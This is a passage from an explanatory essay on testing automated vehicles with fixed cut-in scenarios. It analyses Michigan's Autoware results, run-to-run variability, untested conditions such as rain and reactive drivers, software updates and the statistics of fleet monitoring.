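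Passing the test makes it unlikely that cut-ins caused all the crashes, but they could still have caused many of them. This rough estimate assumes that Autoware met a cut-in every 20 km, as the Dutch test car did, or about 27 between crashes. If every crash were a cut-in collision, Autoware would fail 3.7% of cut-ins and have only a 2% chance of passing 108 independent runs. If half the crashes were cut-in collisions, the chance would be 13%.

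An earlier version of the study, from May 2025, makes the contrast harder to interpret. It reports the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time, but Autoware failed the cut-in test, with collisions in 14 of 46 cases. Both versions give a total of six passes out of 14, but four of the individual verdicts changed:

| Test | May 2025: cases with a collision | October 2026: runs with a collision | Change |
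|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 | Fail to pass |
| Car drifting into the lane, same direction | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 | Fail to pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 | Pass to fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 | Pass to fail |

The 2026 paper doesn't explain these changes. The choice of cases is unlikely to be the only reason, because in a test with a car turning right across Autoware's path, both versions list 72 cases but the number with a collision fell from 39 to three. The researchers probably reran the 14 tests with different software or a different set-up and kept the old crash rate. If so, the pass and the crash rate describe slightly different systems.

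The assessment also included track tests, but none of a cut-in. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed five cases with a left-turning car and five with a pedestrian stepping into the road. Five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers intended these runs only to show that the method works on a track. A Lincoln with Autoware drove among simulated cars and crashed several times. In one crash, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still hit it.

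### Results that change from run to run

The method treats a passed case as free of hidden failures, although the researchers ran each case three times because results can vary. If a vehicle has a 10% chance of a collision in a case, it passes all three runs 73% of the time (0.9³). A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. For 36 cases, that is 1,044 runs, or more than 100 hours on a track at ten runs an hour.

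Running each case three times is much more likely to reveal a weakness that affects every case than one confined to a single case. If the chance of a collision were 10% in all 36 cases, Autoware would have passed all 108 runs only about once in 90,000 attempts.

Such cases did occur in other tests. In the test with a right-turning car, one case ended in a collision in one of its three runs, and another in two. In the first case, the TTC at the start was 1.25 s in the run with the collision and 1.26 to 1.28 s in the other two. Autoware braked in those two runs but not in the one with the collision. A difference of a hundredth of a second, far smaller than a track team could control, may have been enough to change the result.

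In the cut-in test, the starting conditions varied much more. The case with the hardest run required 4.9 m/s² in the third round but less than 2 m/s² in the first two. Repeating a case therefore doesn't always reproduce the same situation, and testers need to check the measured values before counting three passes as three pieces of evidence.

### Other drivers who react

In the Michigan cut-in test, once the other car starts to change lanes, it stops responding to the test vehicle. Part I explains that this makes the test easier to run on a track. The test is harder than real traffic if a real driver would have turned back or sped up to make room, and easier if a real driver would have braked suddenly.

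If the other car in a test never reacts, it can also cause collisions that a real driver would avoid. In two roundabout cases, Autoware passed in front of a merging car, then braked almost to a standstill. The other car, moving at about 2 m/s, hit it from behind in all six runs. An attentive driver at that speed would probably have stopped. The collisions still revealed a fault in Autoware, because stopping just after taking the right of way is dangerous.

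The cut-in test has no car behind the test vehicle, so it can't show whether the vehicle brakes too hard for a following driver. Braking at 2 m/s² is gentle enough for most following drivers, but a system that braked at 7 m/s² for every cut-in would also pass. Liu and colleagues partly address this by grading caution separately from collisions. They rated Autoware too cautious in 81% of their 108 runs. In 67 of the runs, it braked harder than it needed to keep half a metre clear of the other car. It then took 14 to 15 s after the lane change to recover 90% of its earlier speed.

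### Situations the parameters leave out

The Michigan researchers also tested a car that drifts partly into the lane instead of completing a lane change. This test uses the same two parameters as the cut-in, and Autoware again had no collisions. But in 31 of the 108 runs, the front of the test vehicle passed the rear of the other car, leaving them partly side by side. A grid of gaps and closing speeds for complete lane changes would not include this situation, however small its steps.

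Such lane changes matter on real roads. Most of the crashes in Solin's sample, described earlier, were not simple cases of a driver hitting a car that had cut in ahead. They involved human drivers, but an automated vehicle can encounter the same lane changes.

The test vehicle may also be doing something else when the cut-in happens, such as approaching a traffic light or pulling over. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such combinations matter for Apollo's planner, which chooses the vehicle's path. The study identified 14 driving situations in the planner's code, including lane following and several kinds of turn, and 80 possible transitions between them. It combined the transitions that its simulator could reproduce with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles, based on ISO 34502.

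A search program then varied the other vehicles' behaviour to provoke failures. In 20,635 tests it found 520 hazardous outcomes, which the researchers traced to 15 causes. They patched four of the causes, and the failures from those four disappeared. The 520 outcomes don't give a failure rate, because the tests were chosen to provoke failures and the count includes runs in which the vehicle got stuck or failed to reach its destination.

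Even after 20,635 tests, Kim and colleagues had triggered only 63% of the possible outcomes of the yes-or-no decisions in Apollo's planner. The results don't separate cut-ins from other behaviour, but a cut-in test on a straight road would mostly run the lane-following code, and many of the planner's decisions belong to other situations.

### Rain, glare and unusual vehicles

The Michigan results provide almost no evidence about perception, because Autoware received the exact positions of other road users, both in simulation and in the Lincoln on the track. The assessment covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather.

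Rain can reduce tyre grip, and spray can delay detection of a vehicle cutting in. On a road where the tyres can provide only 4 m/s² of deceleration, a car that responds after 0.35 s needs a gap of 19.3 m to avoid a collision at a closing speed of 40 km/h, instead of the 14.2 m in Regulation No. 157. Most cut-ins between those distances are avoidable on a dry road but not on this one. If spray also delays detection by half a second, the car needs another 5.6 m. A grid run in dry weather can't show whether the system allows for either effect by driving more slowly or leaving more room.

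Glare or an unusual vehicle, such as a low trailer or a car with a reflective side, can make a system miss an easy cut-in without changing the gap, the closing speed or the braking required. Testers could add these conditions as parameters, but only the ones they think of. Even the standard test object can be an unusual vehicle, as the radar on Thatcham's Toyota may have had trouble with the side of the soft target.

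### New software and familiar tests

A test result applies to the software version that was tested. Autoware's developers released a fix after Liu and colleagues reported that the software got stuck in a roundabout. The fix improved the software, but the tested version was no longer the current one. Kim and colleagues saw no apparent side effects from their four patches, but a larger update, such as a retrained neural network, can change behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

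Manufacturers can also adapt their software to a test they know. Zhang and colleagues warn that driving software optimised for existing benchmarks can score well and still force its way into gaps, break traffic rules or block other vehicles. They base this on earlier research into driving benchmarks, not on cut-in ratings. Even without intending to cheat, engineers who run the published cases every night and fix whatever fails will gradually make the software better at those cases than at others.

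The Michigan method makes such tuning somewhat harder because it calculates the cases from each vehicle's own normal speed. The Tesla's cases, for example, were based on its speed of 8.9 m/s. But vehicles with different normal speeds face different cases, so their results are harder to compare.

### Why fixed cases are still worth running

The Michigan results also show how useful fixed cases can be. In the test with a car turning left across Autoware's path, 55 of the 99 cases ended in a collision in all three runs, and the other 44 never did. A developer could rerun any of the 55 after changing Autoware to see whether the change had helped. In most of these collisions, Autoware braked about two seconds late or not at all, a problem the developer could not identify from the crash rate of one every 332 miles.

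Fixed cases reveal serious faults quickly. When a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crossing, Autoware hit them in 26 of 33 cases. A tester who ran three of those cases, chosen at random, once each would have had a 0.6% chance of missing the fault. For a fault this frequent, a larger or more sophisticated test takes more work without changing the verdict.

Such faults may matter more than rare situations. Part I cites a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding which found that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This doesn't mean that rain or a reckless driver is harmless, because vehicles spend most of their time in ordinary conditions. But a regulator who neglected simple cases in favour of rare ones would miss many crashes.

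Fixed tests are also quicker to run. All 14 Michigan tests took 2,349 runs, most of them only seconds long, while estimating the crash rate took 936 hours of computing. A track laboratory can run a few cut-ins in a day, but it can't recreate thousands of laps of town traffic with real cars.

Fixed cases also give an authority a clear legal basis for its decision. If it refuses approval because a vehicle hit a car that cut in 20 m ahead at a closing speed of 40 km/h, the manufacturer can check the recording and repeat the run. A manufacturer could dispute a simulated crash rate by questioning the traffic model, often with good reason. The 2025 version reports that simulated human drivers crashed almost exactly as often as real ones in Michigan, but the researchers had adjusted the traffic model to the same crash data, so the match is not an independent check. An error in the traffic model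 is unlikely to explain a 1,000-fold difference, but it could easily determine whether a system appears 20% safer or 20% more dangerous than people.

Scoring each scenario separately also makes vehicles easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues scored their competition this way because a few random violations on a long route can distort the total, and because a low score in one scenario points to a particular weakness.

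### Hidden values, random cases and monitoring

An authority can keep the exact test values secret until the test, as Regulation No. 157 permits, so that manufacturers cannot tune their systems to them. To keep results comparable, it could use the same secret cases for every vehicle in a year, then publish them and choose new ones. But secrecy does not increase how much of the parameter space 36 cases cover.

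Drawing new random values for every assessment becomes more likely to expose a fault over time, because each draw is another chance to hit a failure region that earlier cases missed. This works only if the fault stays in the software from one assessment to the next, and vehicles with the fault may be on the road in the meantime. Randomizing gaps and speeds also doesn't test how the vehicle handles rain, drivers who react or cars alongside unless the testers vary those conditions too.

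Monitoring vehicles in service covers all of these conditions, including ones that nobody thought to test. If a fleet drove 10,000 miles a day with a system as bad as the simulated Autoware, it would have about 30 crashes on the first day, and monitoring would reveal the problem. But a fixed test could have found many of the same faults before anyone was at risk.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Suppose human drivers have three crashes per million miles and a fleet has six. An authority needs about 3 million miles, or 300 days at 10,000 miles a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then the fleet will have had about 18 crashes, half of which human drivers would have avoided.

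If the manufacturer updates the software every month, each version drives only 300,000 miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average 0.9 crashes and the fleet 1.8, which is too few to tell a good update from a bad one. Near-crashes and hard braking are more frequent and would give an earlier warning, if they predict crashes. To compare a new version with the previous one before releasing it, the manufacturer still needs to run both through the same cases.
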